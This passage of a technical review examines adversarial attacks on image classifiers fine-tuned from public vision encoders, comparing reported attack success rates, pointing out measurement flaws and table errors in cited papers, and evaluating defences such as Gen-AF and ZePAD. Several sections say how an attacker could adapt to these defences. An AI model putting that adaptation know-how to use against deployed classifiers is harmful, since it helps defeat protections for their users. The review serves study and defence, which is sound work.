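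DTA reduced the segmentation model's overlap score on ADE20k, a dataset of varied scenes, by 68%, from 48.1 to 15.5. PAP reduced it to 17.5 and NRDM to 24.0. The object detector's precision score fell by only 31%. A stricter version of that score, which requires the predicted boxes to match the true ones more closely, fell from 56.6 to 38.0.

The detector's resistance may be partly due to how it was tested. Detectors often pad images to a common size, so Zheng and colleagues perturbed only a 448-by-448 region in the upper left corner. In the segmentation test, the region was 512 by 512. An attack is unlikely to hide objects outside the perturbed region.

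Çağatan and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders on segmentation and detection, using attacks designed for those tasks. On PascalVOC, the attacks lowered the average overlap score of segmentation models from 76.7 to 19.6 with frozen self-supervised encoders, and from 71.3 to 15.5 with fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse both with and without an attack.

For detecting people, average precision under attack was 18.1 with frozen encoders and 19.4 with fine-tuned ones, a negligible difference. This suggests that the parts added for each task matter more than the encoder, which would explain why fine-tuning the encoder offers so little protection in these tests. However, the attacks were not computed from a public encoder alone, so the results do not show how well a downstream-agnostic attack survives fine-tuning.

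### TDAA after fine-tuning

A targeted attack should lose more effectiveness from retraining, because the attacked image has to land near one point in embedding space. In their test of TDAA, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six of their ten encoders on STL10 together with the heads, then attacked the derivatives with generators trained on the public versions. The table gives targeted fooling rates in percent, averaged over the three surrogate datasets.

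| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| VIbCReg | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SupCon | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SwAV | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SimCLR | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| NNCLR | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| ReSSL | 99.6 | 84.3 |

The attack's success rate dropped substantially only for ReSSL, and the size of the drop depended on the attacker's surrogate data. The rate fell from 98.9% to 70.7% with CIFAR-10 images, but only from 100% to 97.1% with Animals10 photos.

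Lei and colleagues explain that a pre-trained encoder is already close to convergence, so fine-tuning mostly changes the head. This fits the experiment, but the choice of task made small changes to the encoder especially likely. The encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are nearly the same as STL10's, so they needed little retraining. The description of the experiment omits the learning rate and the length of fine-tuning, which both affect how far the weights can move.

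The choice of encoders also favours the attack. Lei and colleagues left out BYOL, W-MSE, MoCo v2+ and MoCo v3. Of all the encoders, W-MSE and MoCo v3 had resisted TDAA best when frozen, with STL10 as the task. On the six encoders they did fine-tune, TDAA's success rate was near 100% beforehand. The results therefore show that TDAA can survive mild fine-tuning where it starts out almost perfect, but not whether it can do so on encoders where it was already weaker.

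### Universal and per-image weaknesses after fine-tuning

Çağatan and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a robust encoder produces a robust derivative. They measured how much ImageNet accuracy each of eight encoders lost under attack, then correlated these losses with those of the encoders' derivatives on nine other classification tasks.

| Attacks | Linear probes | Fine-tuned derivatives |
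|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Per-image | 0.88 | 0.36 |

A test on ImageNet predicts the damage from both kinds of attack well for linear probes. After fine-tuning, it still predicts the damage from universal attacks but not from per-image ones. The drop for per-image attacks is even larger in rank correlation, which falls from 0.79 for linear probes to 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal attacks, the rank correlation rises slightly, from 0.83 to 0.88. With only eight encoders, one unusual result can move these figures considerably, but the contrast is large.

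Universal perturbations may exploit systematic weaknesses that an encoder acquires in pre-training, while weaknesses to per-image attacks seem to depend more on the fine-tuning. The results for individual encoders are consistent with this. MoCo v3 had the smallest losses both before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its losses averaged 38% under universal attacks and 45% under per-image attacks. The supervised encoder's linear probes lost 63% under per-image attacks, among the worst results, but its fine-tuned derivatives lost 47%, slightly less than average.

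Fine-tuning reduced the damage from universal attacks on some tasks but increased it on others. The average over the eight encoders fell from 75% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 86% to 60% on CIFAR-100. It rose from 21% to 24% on pets and from 27% to just over 35% on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects. The linear probes had already been fairly resistant on those last two tasks.

Because the two studies measured different things, these findings do not necessarily contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, whose per-image attack fooled fully fine-tuned derivatives far more often than the universal PAP did. Çağatan and colleagues compared a model's robustness before and after fine-tuning. Most of their per-image attacks used the gradients or outputs of the model under attack, so attacks on a fine-tuned model could exploit its new weights. Zheng and colleagues crafted each adversarial image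 on the public encoder and tested whether that same image fooled the derivative.

A correlation of 0.93 means that the encoders most vulnerable to universal attacks before fine-tuning are still the most vulnerable afterwards, but it doesn't mean that universal attacks do more damage. In the same study, per-image attacks still removed more accuracy than universal ones after fine-tuning. An attacker who has the image in advance can therefore expect a per-image attack to do more damage, while a developer comparing encoders before fine-tuning can learn more from their resistance to universal attacks.

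### Task, length of training and model size

#### Unfamiliar tasks

On house numbers, DTA's success rate was low only when DINO was fully fine-tuned. DTA fooled 90.3% of the same images when AdaptFormer was used instead, and it also succeeded against fully fine-tuned classifiers built on MAE (84.3%) and AugReg (89.9%). The DINO result suggests that a derivative is safer when its task is far from the pre-training data, because fine-tuning then has to change the encoder more. Close-up digits look quite unlike most ImageNet photos, although the other results show that this difference was not enough by itself to protect a classifier.

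Arakelyan and colleagues found that proxy attacks were weaker on flowers and pets than on the two CIFAR tasks. They treat flowers and pets as the more specialised tasks, but both consist of ordinary photographs, which are also common in ImageNet. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that distance from the pre-training data protects a derivative. None of the four studies varied that distance alone, so its effect remains uncertain.

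#### Longer training

None of the four varied the length of fine-tuning either. The only direct evidence of its effect is Ban and Dong's test on STL10, in which a derivative became more vulnerable to PAP between epochs 5 and 19.

Longer pre-training slightly reduced the damage from attacks. Çağatan and colleagues compared two encoders at different points in pre-training by attacking their ImageNet classifiers. MoCo v3's accuracy loss under universal attacks fell from 40% at 100 epochs to 36% at 1,000. SwAV's fell from 54% at 100 epochs to 47% at 400, then rose to 50% at 800. Losses under per-image attacks fell by 2 to 3 points. These tests did not involve fine-tuning on a new task.

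#### Larger models

There is better evidence that model size affects attack success. Zheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned three sizes of the AugReg transformer on four tasks. DTA's average success rate was 93.1% against the small model, 88.3% against the base model and 75.3% against the large one. NRDM's rates were 74.4%, 91.1% and 58.2%, respectively. The large model was the hardest to fool with both attacks, but with NRDM the base model was easier to fool than the small one.

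The figures for the base model are unreliable, because the study's main results give a different DTA average, 95.2%, on what should be the same model and tasks. The fall from base to large is therefore either 13 or 20 points, and it is unclear whether the base model is any safer than the small one.

The large model's advantage was mostly on tasks with ten classes. DTA fooled it on 41.1% of house numbers and 71.5% of CIFAR-10 images, but on 92.0% of CIFAR-100 images and 96.3% of food photos. Some of the advantage may come from DTA's design. It attacks at most four layers at the end of its search, and the large model has 24 layers while the base model has 12. An attack adapted to deeper networks might narrow the gap.

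## How success is counted and why the reported rates disagree

Many reported success rates for these attacks are error rates, which include images the classifier would have got wrong without the attack. Other papers exclude those images, so equally effective attacks can have very different published rates.

### Several rates for one attack

Suppose a classifier is right on 600 of 1,000 clean images, and an attack makes it wrong on 180 of those 600. The attack also moves 200 of the other 400 images from one wrong label to another.

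| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under attack | (400 + 180) / 1,000 | 58% |
| Predictions changed | (180 + 200) / 1,000 | 38% |
| Correctly classified images that become wrong | 180 / 600 | 30% |
| Accuracy lost | 60% − 42% | 18 points |

On a classifier with 60% clean accuracy, an attack with no effect would produce a 40% error rate and score zero on the other measures. The error rate also depends heavily on the classifier's clean accuracy. An attack that fooled 30% of correctly classified images would produce a 58% error rate on this classifier but only 33.5% on one with 95% clean accuracy.

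If a paper reports the clean accuracy A and the accuracy under attack A′, a reader can estimate the third measure as 1 − A′/A, the share of accuracy removed. In the example, this is 1 − 0.42/0.60 = 30%. The estimate is slightly too low if the attack accidentally corrects some of the classifier's mistakes. If it corrected 20 of the 400 mistakes, A′ would be 44% and the estimate would be 27%.

Zheng and colleagues publish clean accuracies for all their derivatives, so their error rates can be converted. The table shows the converted rates, in percent, for fully fine-tuned classifiers, using averages over the ten tasks.

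| Encoder | Clean error | Error under PAP | Accuracy removed by PAP | Error under DTA | Accuracy removed by DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17.6 | 94.7 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 93.7 |
| AugReg | 13.4 | 34.4 | 24.2 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| DINO | 11.7 | 23.0 | 12.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 |

The choice of measure matters mainly for weak attacks. About half of PAP's 23.0% success rate on DINO comes from mistakes the classifiers make without an attack. The problem can be worse on individual tasks. The aircraft classifier derived from MAE misclassifies 51.8% of clean images, so an attack that did nothing would still be counted as successful on more than half of them.

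### What total failure scores

AdvEncoder's patches reached about the success rates expected if the classifier gave every image the same label, which are 90% with ten equally sized classes and 99% with a hundred. A 90% success rate on a ten-class task therefore means that the classifier does no better than chance, and the other 10% of images are labeled correctly by coincidence. An attack can exceed 90% only by steering images away from their own classes, as DTA did on STL10 with AugReg (93.3%).

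The ten tasks used by Ban and Dong and by Zheng and colleagues have between 10 and 200 classes. A classifier that gave the same answer for every image in a task would have an average error rate of roughly 95% to 96%. On MAE, the error rate under PAP averaged 95.3% in Ban and Dong's study and 94.7% in Zheng and colleagues' study, and under DTA it averaged 94.8%, so the classifiers failed almost completely in all three cases.

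Some reported success rates exactly equal the error rate of a classifier that gives every image the same label. The food task has 101 classes, so such a classifier is wrong on 100/101 of the images, or 99.01%. Zheng and colleagues report 99.01% for both PAP and DTA on the MAE derivatives tuned with LoRA, and again on those tuned with AdaptFormer. Results like these can't show which attack is stronger.

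### Three measurements of PAP

Three research groups have measured PAP, with very different results.

| | Ban and Dong, 2022 | Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP's success rate (%) | 72.2–95.3 | 24.7–53.6 | 23.0–94.7 |
| Encoders | 2 ResNets (SimCLRv2), 1 vision transformer (MAE) | 6 ResNet-18s | 3 vision transformers (MAE, AugReg, DINO) |
| Derivatives | fully fine-tuned | linear probes | fully fine-tuned |
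| Tasks | ten | STL10 | the same ten |
| Image width (pixels) | 224 | 64 | 224 |
| Budget | 12.75/255 | 10/255 | 10/255 |
| Images used to compute PAP | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | not stated |
| Clean errors count as successes | yes | apparently not | yes |

The first range covers the version of PAP with noise images on the three main encoders. The second covers all three versions of PAP.

The encoder is the best-supported explanation for the gap. The 2024 study used the same tasks, budget and tuning method for all three encoders, and PAP's results still ranged from 23.0% to 94.7%. The MAE vision transformer is the only encoder type that two of the studies share, and their results for it agree to within a percentage point. But both results are near the maximum, so they show little about the effect of the difference in budget.

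Some of the remaining gap comes from the tasks. On STL10, which all three studies include, Ban and Dong report rates for PAP of 45.1% on the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50 and 41.9% on the MoCo ResNet-50. Both are within the range of 30.6% to 53.6% that Zhou and colleagues found for the same version of PAP on ResNet-18s, but the rate for the SimCLRv2 ResNet-101 is much higher, at 90.1%. In the 2024 study, PAP's error rates on STL10 were 4.2% for DINO, 5.4% for AugReg and 89.9% for MAE.

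How success is measured also contributes to the gap. Zhou and colleagues give no formula for their success rate, but it can hardly be the plain error rate, because one version of PAP scored 24.7% on their NNCLR classifier, which misclassifies 34.1% of clean STL10 images. If they counted only images that were classified correctly before the attack, the 40.0% average for the version of PAP with noise would correspond to an error rate of about 61%, which would close about two thirds of the gap to the lowest of the three main averages from 2022.

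Two further differences probably lowered PAP's success rate in the 2023 comparison. The perturbation budget was about a fifth smaller than in the original PAP paper, and the attacker computed the perturbation on CIFAR-10 rather than on the encoder's pre-training images, which PAP was designed to use. The type of downstream classifier is unlikely to explain the lower rate, since linear probes should be easier to fool than fully fine-tuned classifiers. None of the three studies varied these factors one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

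### Choices that raise or blur the rates

#### Selecting the best result

Ban and Dong report the best of four checkpoints. Suppose all four have a true success rate of 70%, and chance moves each measurement by a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the four will then average about 73%. They also used success rates to choose the range of noise images and to compare eight weights for the noise term. They applied the best-of-four rule to the rival attacks too, so it affects the level of the rates more than the ranking. But because each experiment was run only once, the rule is a reason to distrust small margins, such as the 2 points by which the basic version of PAP beat UAP-EPGD on ResNet-50.

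Zheng and colleagues also report only the best result for each attack. They acknowledge that the best threshold for DTA may vary in practice, and that an attacker who knows more about the task could tune it better.

#### Errors in the tables

Zheng and colleagues' comparison of model sizes contains a copying error. All the models compared are supposed to be AugReg transformers, but PAP's four rates for the base model (8.43%, 47.08%, 21.73% and 5.38%) are identical to the DINO rates in the main results. The AugReg rates in the main results are 19.71%, 42.06%, 48.63% and 30.71%. Using these rates raises PAP's average on the base model from 20.7% to 35.3%. Its average is 16.8% on the small model and 4.8% on the large one.

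DTA's row for the base model also differs from the main results, on three of the four tasks. Replacing both rows with the main results reduces DTA's lead over PAP across the three sizes from 71.5 to 68.9 points, which doesn't change the overall conclusion. The large model's 4.8% probably consists mostly of ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the classifier was wrong on only 0.9% of attacked images.

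Some task labels in the 2022 study are wrong. Three of PAP's rates on ResNet-50 (69.39%, 95.02% and 85.05%) appear under aircraft, birds and house numbers in the main results, but under house numbers, aircraft and birds in an appendix. The columns for MAE also look shuffled, because the table gives 99.43% for CIFAR-10, far above the 90% error rate expected from guessing among ten classes, and exactly 90.00% for pets, which has 37 classes. Shuffled columns don't change the averages, but they make comparisons of single tasks across papers less certain, including the STL10 comparison above.

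#### Weak victims and familiar tasks

The classifiers in the 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues were not very accurate. With ImageNet encoders and images 64 pixels wide, their clean accuracy on STL10 was 61% to 66%, compared with 97% to 99% for the fully fine-tuned vision transformers of Zheng and colleagues. A classifier that is often wrong may be only narrowly right on many images, so a small shift in the embedding is enough to change its answer. A high attack success rate against such a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on one that a company would deploy.

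The surrogate data can also resemble the downstream task's data too closely, as in the many tests of AdvEncoder and TDAA that pair CIFAR-10 with STL10. The traffic-sign results better indicate how often an attack would succeed if the attacker knew nothing about the task.

#### Clean errors in newer work

Recent studies do not all measure success the same way. Arakelyan and colleagues (2025) and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) both divide all errors by the size of the whole test set. The 2026 paper, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, benchmarks more than 100 attacks that transfer between separately trained classifiers.

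In their results, I-FGSM, a basic iterative attack computed on a ResNet-50, had a success rate of 7.5% against an ordinary vision transformer and 39.7% against a classifier adversarially trained to resist attacks. GRA, a much stronger attack, raised the rate to 46.3% against the transformer but only to 49.7% against the defended classifier. The most likely explanation is that the defended classifier misclassifies over a third of clean images, which makes it look easy to attack.

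### Whether an average helps with a single image

Even an accurate average success rate may be of little use to an attacker with one image and one attempt. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of a person trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system. This person would not accept the 20% chance of being caught that an attack with an 80% success rate leaves. Katzir and Elovici argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat by reporting averages, because an attacker cannot predict whether a particular image will fool a particular unseen model.

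To test this, they gave the attacker almost everything except the victim's weights. They trained one surrogate network on CIFAR-10 and 100 victims with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 photos on the surrogate and tried them on every victim. An adversarial image fooled 36% of the victims on average, and almost none fooled all of them.

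Katzir and Elovici repeated the attack with a second surrogate that differed from the first only in its starting weights. Corresponding images had the same outcome 80% of the time, but mainly because both failed. Once they excluded images that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27%. In another test, they used a neural network to craft adversarial images of handwritten digits. These fooled other neural networks 8% of the time and random forests, a different kind of classifier, 74% of the time. The correlation between an image's success on the two kinds of victim was only 0.24, so success on one kind only weakly predicted success on the other.

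Arakelyan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that claims about transfer are often overstated. But its argument is weaker for a classifier built on a public encoder. It found transfer unpredictable between networks trained separately, whereas a linear probe contains the encoder that the attacker used. Katzir and Elovici's attack also produced images just past the surrogate's decision boundary, which another network may not share, while attacks on an embedding usually push it as far as the budget allows. When such an attack succeeds on nearly every image, the average success rate also predicts the result for most individual images. The objection still applies when an attack succeeds on only some images. PAP removes about 13% of the accuracy of DINO's fine-tuned derivatives, and the attacker doesn't know which images account for the loss.

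In their handwritten-digit test, an adversarial image's success across victims had a standard deviation of 0.18 overall, but only 0.02 among images made from the same original. Success therefore depended mostly on the original image, so an attacker who can choose the image might learn to pick one that raises the chance of success.

Elovici pursued this a year later with two colleagues. Levy, Elovici and Mirsky (2022), in *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples*, rank images before the attack:

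1. Compute adversarial images on one surrogate.
2. Show them to several other surrogates, three in their experiments.
3. Score each image by the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability that a surrogate gives to the true label.
4. Use only the images with the highest scores against the victim.

In one ImageNet test, adversarial images fooled the network used to compute them 98% of the time, but fooled a separately trained network of the same design only about 20% of the time. In a 2024 revision, Levy and colleagues report that ranking candidate images by how likely they were to fool the target raised success from about 20%, the rate for random selection, to near the upper bound, and to 100% in some scenarios. This answers much of the 2021 argument for an attacker who can choose among images, but an attacker who must use one particular picture can only rank different perturbations of it.

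An attacker with a public encoder could apply the same idea by training several derivatives of it on guessed tasks and testing the images on them. Scoring images by the token similarity that DTA computes might take less compute, but Zheng and colleagues tested that similarity only as a predictor of average success, not of which individual images will work.

### What a comparable test would report

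A reader could compare two attacks on derivatives fairly if both papers gave the following:

- **Clean accuracy for every victim.** Without it, nobody can separate the attack's effect from ordinary mistakes.
- **A random-noise control at the same budget.** Ban and Dong came close by adding 0.05 to every pixel, which gave average error rates of 12.5% to 13.8%. But uniform brightening leaves edges and textures almost unchanged. Noise with random signs is a stricter control, and in *Headless Horseman* it doubled a classifier's error rate.
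- **The budget, the norm and the image size.** TDAA's rates are hard to interpret because its budget is missing.
- **The tuning recipe**, including which layers the developer trained, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs, which affected PAP's success on STL10.
- **Success among correctly classified images**, along with the score for total failure on that task.

Researchers should fix the attack's settings before testing it on the victim classifiers, and repeat the test with several encoders. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that computing attacks on a single surrogate, a common practice, can overestimate how well they transfer, because a favourable surrogate can produce high rates by itself. An attacker can't easily tell which surrogate will be favourable. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine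 Learning* (2025), ranking 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by their own robustness did not reliably predict how well attacks computed on them transferred.

Some work in neighbouring fields already follows parts of this standard. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only fake images that the detector caught before the attack, to separate the attack's effect from the detector's existing errors. For image-text retrieval, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) similarly counts only matches that were originally correct. Levy and colleagues had likewise removed every misclassified image from their test sets.

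The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares attacks under common conditions, with 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. Some published methods did not beat established baselines under these conditions, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that earlier comparisons were unfair. There seems to be no such benchmark yet for attacks computed on a public encoder and tested on models derived from it.

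## Defences tested against these attacks

Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a classifier still labels correctly. A defence with high robust accuracy can still make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

Someone who builds a classifier on a public encoder controls its input processing, head and fine-tuning, and can keep the resulting weights private. The encoder's publisher can make it more robust during pre-training, but an attacker can download the hardened encoder and compute attacks on it. Most tests of builders' defences use perturbations computed on the original public encoder, so they measure protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

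### Noise, compression and pruning

The defence that takes the least computation is to alter each image before classifying it. In the 2023 AdvEncoder study, Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images in a CIFAR-10 task. Stronger noise made the classifier much less accurate but only slightly weakened the universal perturbation and barely affected the patch. Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, also failed to stop the attack at rates from 10% to 70%. The attack still worked after full fine-tuning of a MoCo v2+ encoder.

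In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) also tested image corruption and weight pruning as defences for traffic-sign classifiers. They used 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression. Even at the highest severity, AdvEncoder changed more than 40% of predictions, and PAP changed more than 55% under every corruption except Gaussian blur. Fog and snow cut clean accuracy by more than 50% on average at the mildest level. Pruning 60% of the weights barely weakened the attacks but reduced accuracy by nearly 30%.

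The tests also covered distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the encoder, and adversarial training of the head alone. Both attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average. Training only the head does not reduce the shift in the embedding.

None of these attacks was adapted to the defence, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better. For example, Zhang and colleagues' attack on ImageBind regained most of its success once they adapted it to JPEG compression.

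### Training on PAP or DTA examples

A builder can also fine-tune the whole derivative on attacked images. In their 2024 study of DTA, Zheng and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 classifiers, using either PAP or DTA examples. They trained at a perturbation budget of 4/255, to limit the loss of clean accuracy, and tested at 10/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Trained on | Clean images | Under PAP | Under DTA |
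|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | PAP | 97.7 | 97.9 | 26.3 |
| AugReg | DTA | 90.5 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| DINO | PAP | 98.3 | 98.4 | 24.4 |
| DINO | DTA | 89.1 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| MAE | PAP | 96.5 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| MAE | DTA | 96.4 | 93.8 | 94.5 |

Training on PAP examples did not protect the DINO classifier against DTA, under which an undefended DINO classifier has 25.2% accuracy. The same training raised the AugReg classifier's accuracy under DTA from 8.1% to 26.3%. Training on DTA examples protected both classifiers against both attacks, but left their clean accuracy 7 to 9 points lower than training on PAP examples did.

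This may reflect how strong the training attack is on a given encoder more than whether it is universal, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as an advantage of per-image attacks. PAP is very effective on MAE, where training on PAP examples protected against DTA even better than training on DTA examples did. PAP is weak on AugReg and DINO, so its examples may have been too easy to teach the classifier much.

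The test covers one task and the same two attacks used in training. Zheng and colleagues did not recompute either attack on the hardened classifiers.

### Gen-AF's two stages

Ordinary adversarial training can damage what the encoder learned in pre-training. Zhou and colleagues designed Gen-AF (Genetic Evolution-Nurtured Adversarial Fine-tuning) to avoid this.

The first stage makes the derivative robust:

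1. Use projected gradient descent to compute an attacked version of every training image.
2. Train the encoder and head to label the attacked images correctly, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the head.
3. Add a penalty whenever the attacked images' distances to one another differ from those of the clean images.

The low learning rate preserves the encoder's existing features, and the penalty preserves how images are arranged in the embedding space. The penalty uses the same kind of neighbour graph that AdvCLIP is designed to disrupt.

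The second stage recovers clean accuracy by retraining the layers that contribute least to robustness. To find them, Gen-AF changes the weights of one layer k at a time and measures the largest rise in the adversarial training loss:

rise_k = max over Δ of L(θ + Δ) − L(θ), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ‖θ_k‖

Here θ holds all the weights, θ_k holds those of layer k, Δ changes only that layer, and γ limits the relative size of the change. Gen-AF then uses clean images to retrain the 20% of layers with the smallest rises and freezes the rest, which preserves most of the robustness from the first stage.

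Accuracy depends heavily on the learning rates. With a SimCLR encoder and STL10 as the downstream task, a first stage with a single optimiser never reached 40% clean or robust accuracy. With separate rates, it reached 77.8% on clean images and 75.9% under AdvEncoder. Clean accuracy fell to 24.5% when the encoder's rate was 0.01 instead of 0.0001. The second stage raised clean accuracy to 82.1% and accuracy under AdvEncoder to 77.5%.

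### Gen-AF's accuracy with and without an attack

Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on ten self-supervised ResNet-18s, with attacks at 10/255 computed on CIFAR-10 images. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the encoders pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Task | Ordinary training, clean | Gen-AF, clean | Gen-AF, under AdvEncoder | Gen-AF, under PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals10 | 63.0 | 89.4 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
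| CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 62.9 | 68.0 |
| Traffic signs | 89.1 | 99.6 | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 71.9 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| STL10 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| House numbers | 71.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 67.5 |

AdvEncoder removed 4% to 22% of the hardened classifiers' accuracy, depending on the task. Without the defence, it changed about 70% of predictions on average.

The defence itself probably did not cause the gains in clean accuracy. The accuracies under ordinary training closely match those of the linear probes in the AdvEncoder study, so the comparison seems to be between a frozen encoder and a retrained one, and retraining alone could explain the gains. The ordinary-training accuracies on house numbers may also be wrong, because they are within 1.6 points of the CIFAR-10 accuracies on all 20 encoders.

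Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy when the encoder already suited the task. For encoders both pre-trained and used on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 85.5%. With BYOL and STL10, it fell from 83.2% to 60.6%. Some of these encoders also remained vulnerable to PAP, which the attacker computed on the encoders' pre-training images. With NNCLR and the 20 ImageNet classes, PAP reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 14.2%.

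Zhou and colleagues compared Gen-AF with three standard adversarial training methods on a SimCLR encoder with STL10. The best of the three, TRADES, reached 50.8% accuracy on clean images and 50.7% under the AdvEncoder attack, while Gen-AF reached 68.7% and 62.3%. Gen-AF lost more accuracy under attack (6.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for TRADES), but it remained more accurate because its clean accuracy was much higher.

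To defend a Gen-AF classifier for traffic signs against patches, Zhou and colleagues also had to blur or otherwise corrupt the images before classifying them. The classifier then labelled more than 90% of patched images correctly.

These tests used only attacks computed on public encoders, not on the hardened models. Gen-AF's algorithm, as printed, also computes its training attacks only once, before fine-tuning, whereas standard adversarial training recomputes them as the weights change. Gen-AF may therefore protect best against attacks computed on the original weights. An attacker who knew about the defence could run Gen-AF on the public encoder with a guessed task and compute attacks on the resulting model, without access to the victim's weights.

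### ZePAD's three encoders

ZePAD, the defence that Lei and colleagues proposed in February 2026, combines three encoders, each with its own head. The builder fine-tunes two public encoders on attacked images and trains the third encoder on clean local data. The builder can then reuse the two public encoders for other tasks without repeating the adversarial fine-tuning.

ZePAD weights each encoder's prediction by its confidence. An encoder's weight is proportional to m·exp(3(m − 0.5)), where m is the highest class probability its head gives. For highest probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are about 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The idea is that the third encoder will be most confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

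The table gives results against AdvEncoder at 10/255, averaged over 11 ResNet-18s pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Task | No defence | ZePAD, adversarially tuned on the task | ZePAD, adversarially tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.6 / 52.0 | 82.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 73.2 |
| Animals10 | 88.5 / 54.2 | 98.1 / 88.5 | 92.1 / 73.9 |
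| Traffic signs | 79.2 / 17.2 | 94.5 / 74.9 | 83.3 / 55.0 |
| House numbers | 66.4 / 13.1 | 94.6 / 87.0 | 77.1 / 59.5 |

Reusing the adversarially tuned encoders worked well for STL10, which resembles CIFAR-10, but lowered robust accuracy by 20 to 28 points on traffic signs and house numbers. Lei and colleagues call ZePAD "zero-sacrifice", which holds for most averages, but clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points with SupCon on CIFAR-10. ZePAD also has to run three encoders on every image.

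Lei and colleagues combine three encoders as a defence. In a test with DINO and Animals10, the combination raised robust accuracy from 35.5% to 59.4% without adversarial training, and to 74.7% with it. These figures are for an attacker who knows only one encoder's pre-training method and data, though the paper also includes a white-box test. Much of the protection comes from the attacker targeting only one of the three encoders. An attacker who knew the design could attack both public encoders together, as X-Transfer does with CLIP encoders.

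### Adversarial pre-training

A publisher can train the encoder on attacked images so that builders receive a hardened one. The two early tests of this defence seem to disagree. In the AdvEncoder study, Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained a SimCLR encoder on ImageNet and used it for CIFAR-10. This slightly weakened the universal perturbation, though it succeeded again at a higher strength, and had no effect on the patch attack.

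Zheng and colleagues used XCiT, a vision transformer that another group had adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at 8/255. Under every attack they tried, the error rate of the resulting classifiers was well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. DTA was the most effective attack, but it did far less damage than to classifiers fine-tuned from ordinary encoders. These error rates include mistakes the classifiers would make without an attack.

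The papers disagree partly about what counts as failure. Zhou and colleagues increased the attack's strength until it worked, and no encoder can resist an unlimited perturbation. Zheng and colleagues kept the perturbation budget at 10/255, close to the 8/255 used in pre-training. Adversarial training at a small budget also gives no reason to expect resistance to patches, which can change the pixels they cover by any amount.

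The encoders and tasks also differed. One encoder was a small ResNet-18 that took images 64 pixels wide, and the other was a much larger transformer that took images 224 pixels wide. CIFAR-10 is also a hard test for an encoder hardened on ImageNet, since Nern and colleagues found such an encoder far less stable on it than on photographs of natural and built scenes. Neither test varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

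The XCiT result is the stronger evidence for a publisher, because the attacker computed the perturbations on the hardened encoder. But the attacker did not have the derivative's retrained weights, and an attacker who had them might do more damage.

### A limit on the harm to a linear head

Nern and colleagues proved in 2022 that an encoder's sensitivity to perturbations limits how much an attack can harm any linear head trained on it. They define the encoder's sensitivity on n images as

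S = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

This is the average of the largest distance that an attack can move each embedding. Calculating it requires no labels, so a publisher can estimate S before anyone has chosen a task. For a linear head with weights W, the theorem states that

average rise in loss ≤ C · L(W) · S

The loss measures how badly the classifier's scores fit the true labels. C is the most the loss can change per unit change in the scores, and L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, C is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest class weight vector.

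The proof uses the fact that the head is linear, so an attack that moves the embedding by Δ changes the score of class j by wⱼ·Δ, which is at most ‖wⱼ‖₂‖Δ‖₂. Multiplying the largest possible score change by C gives an upper bound on the rise in loss. A second theorem gives the margin condition under which a single image keeps its label.

The inequality holds for any fixed set of images if the head is linear and the loss has a bounded rate of change. To extend it to new images, Nern and colleagues also assume that the loss never exceeds some value C₂, that the images are an independent random sample, and that the classifier was not fitted to that sample. The inequality then holds with probability at least 1 − ρ if its limit is raised by C₂·√(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)). If C₂ is 10, n is 10,000 and ρ is 0.05, this adds about 0.14.

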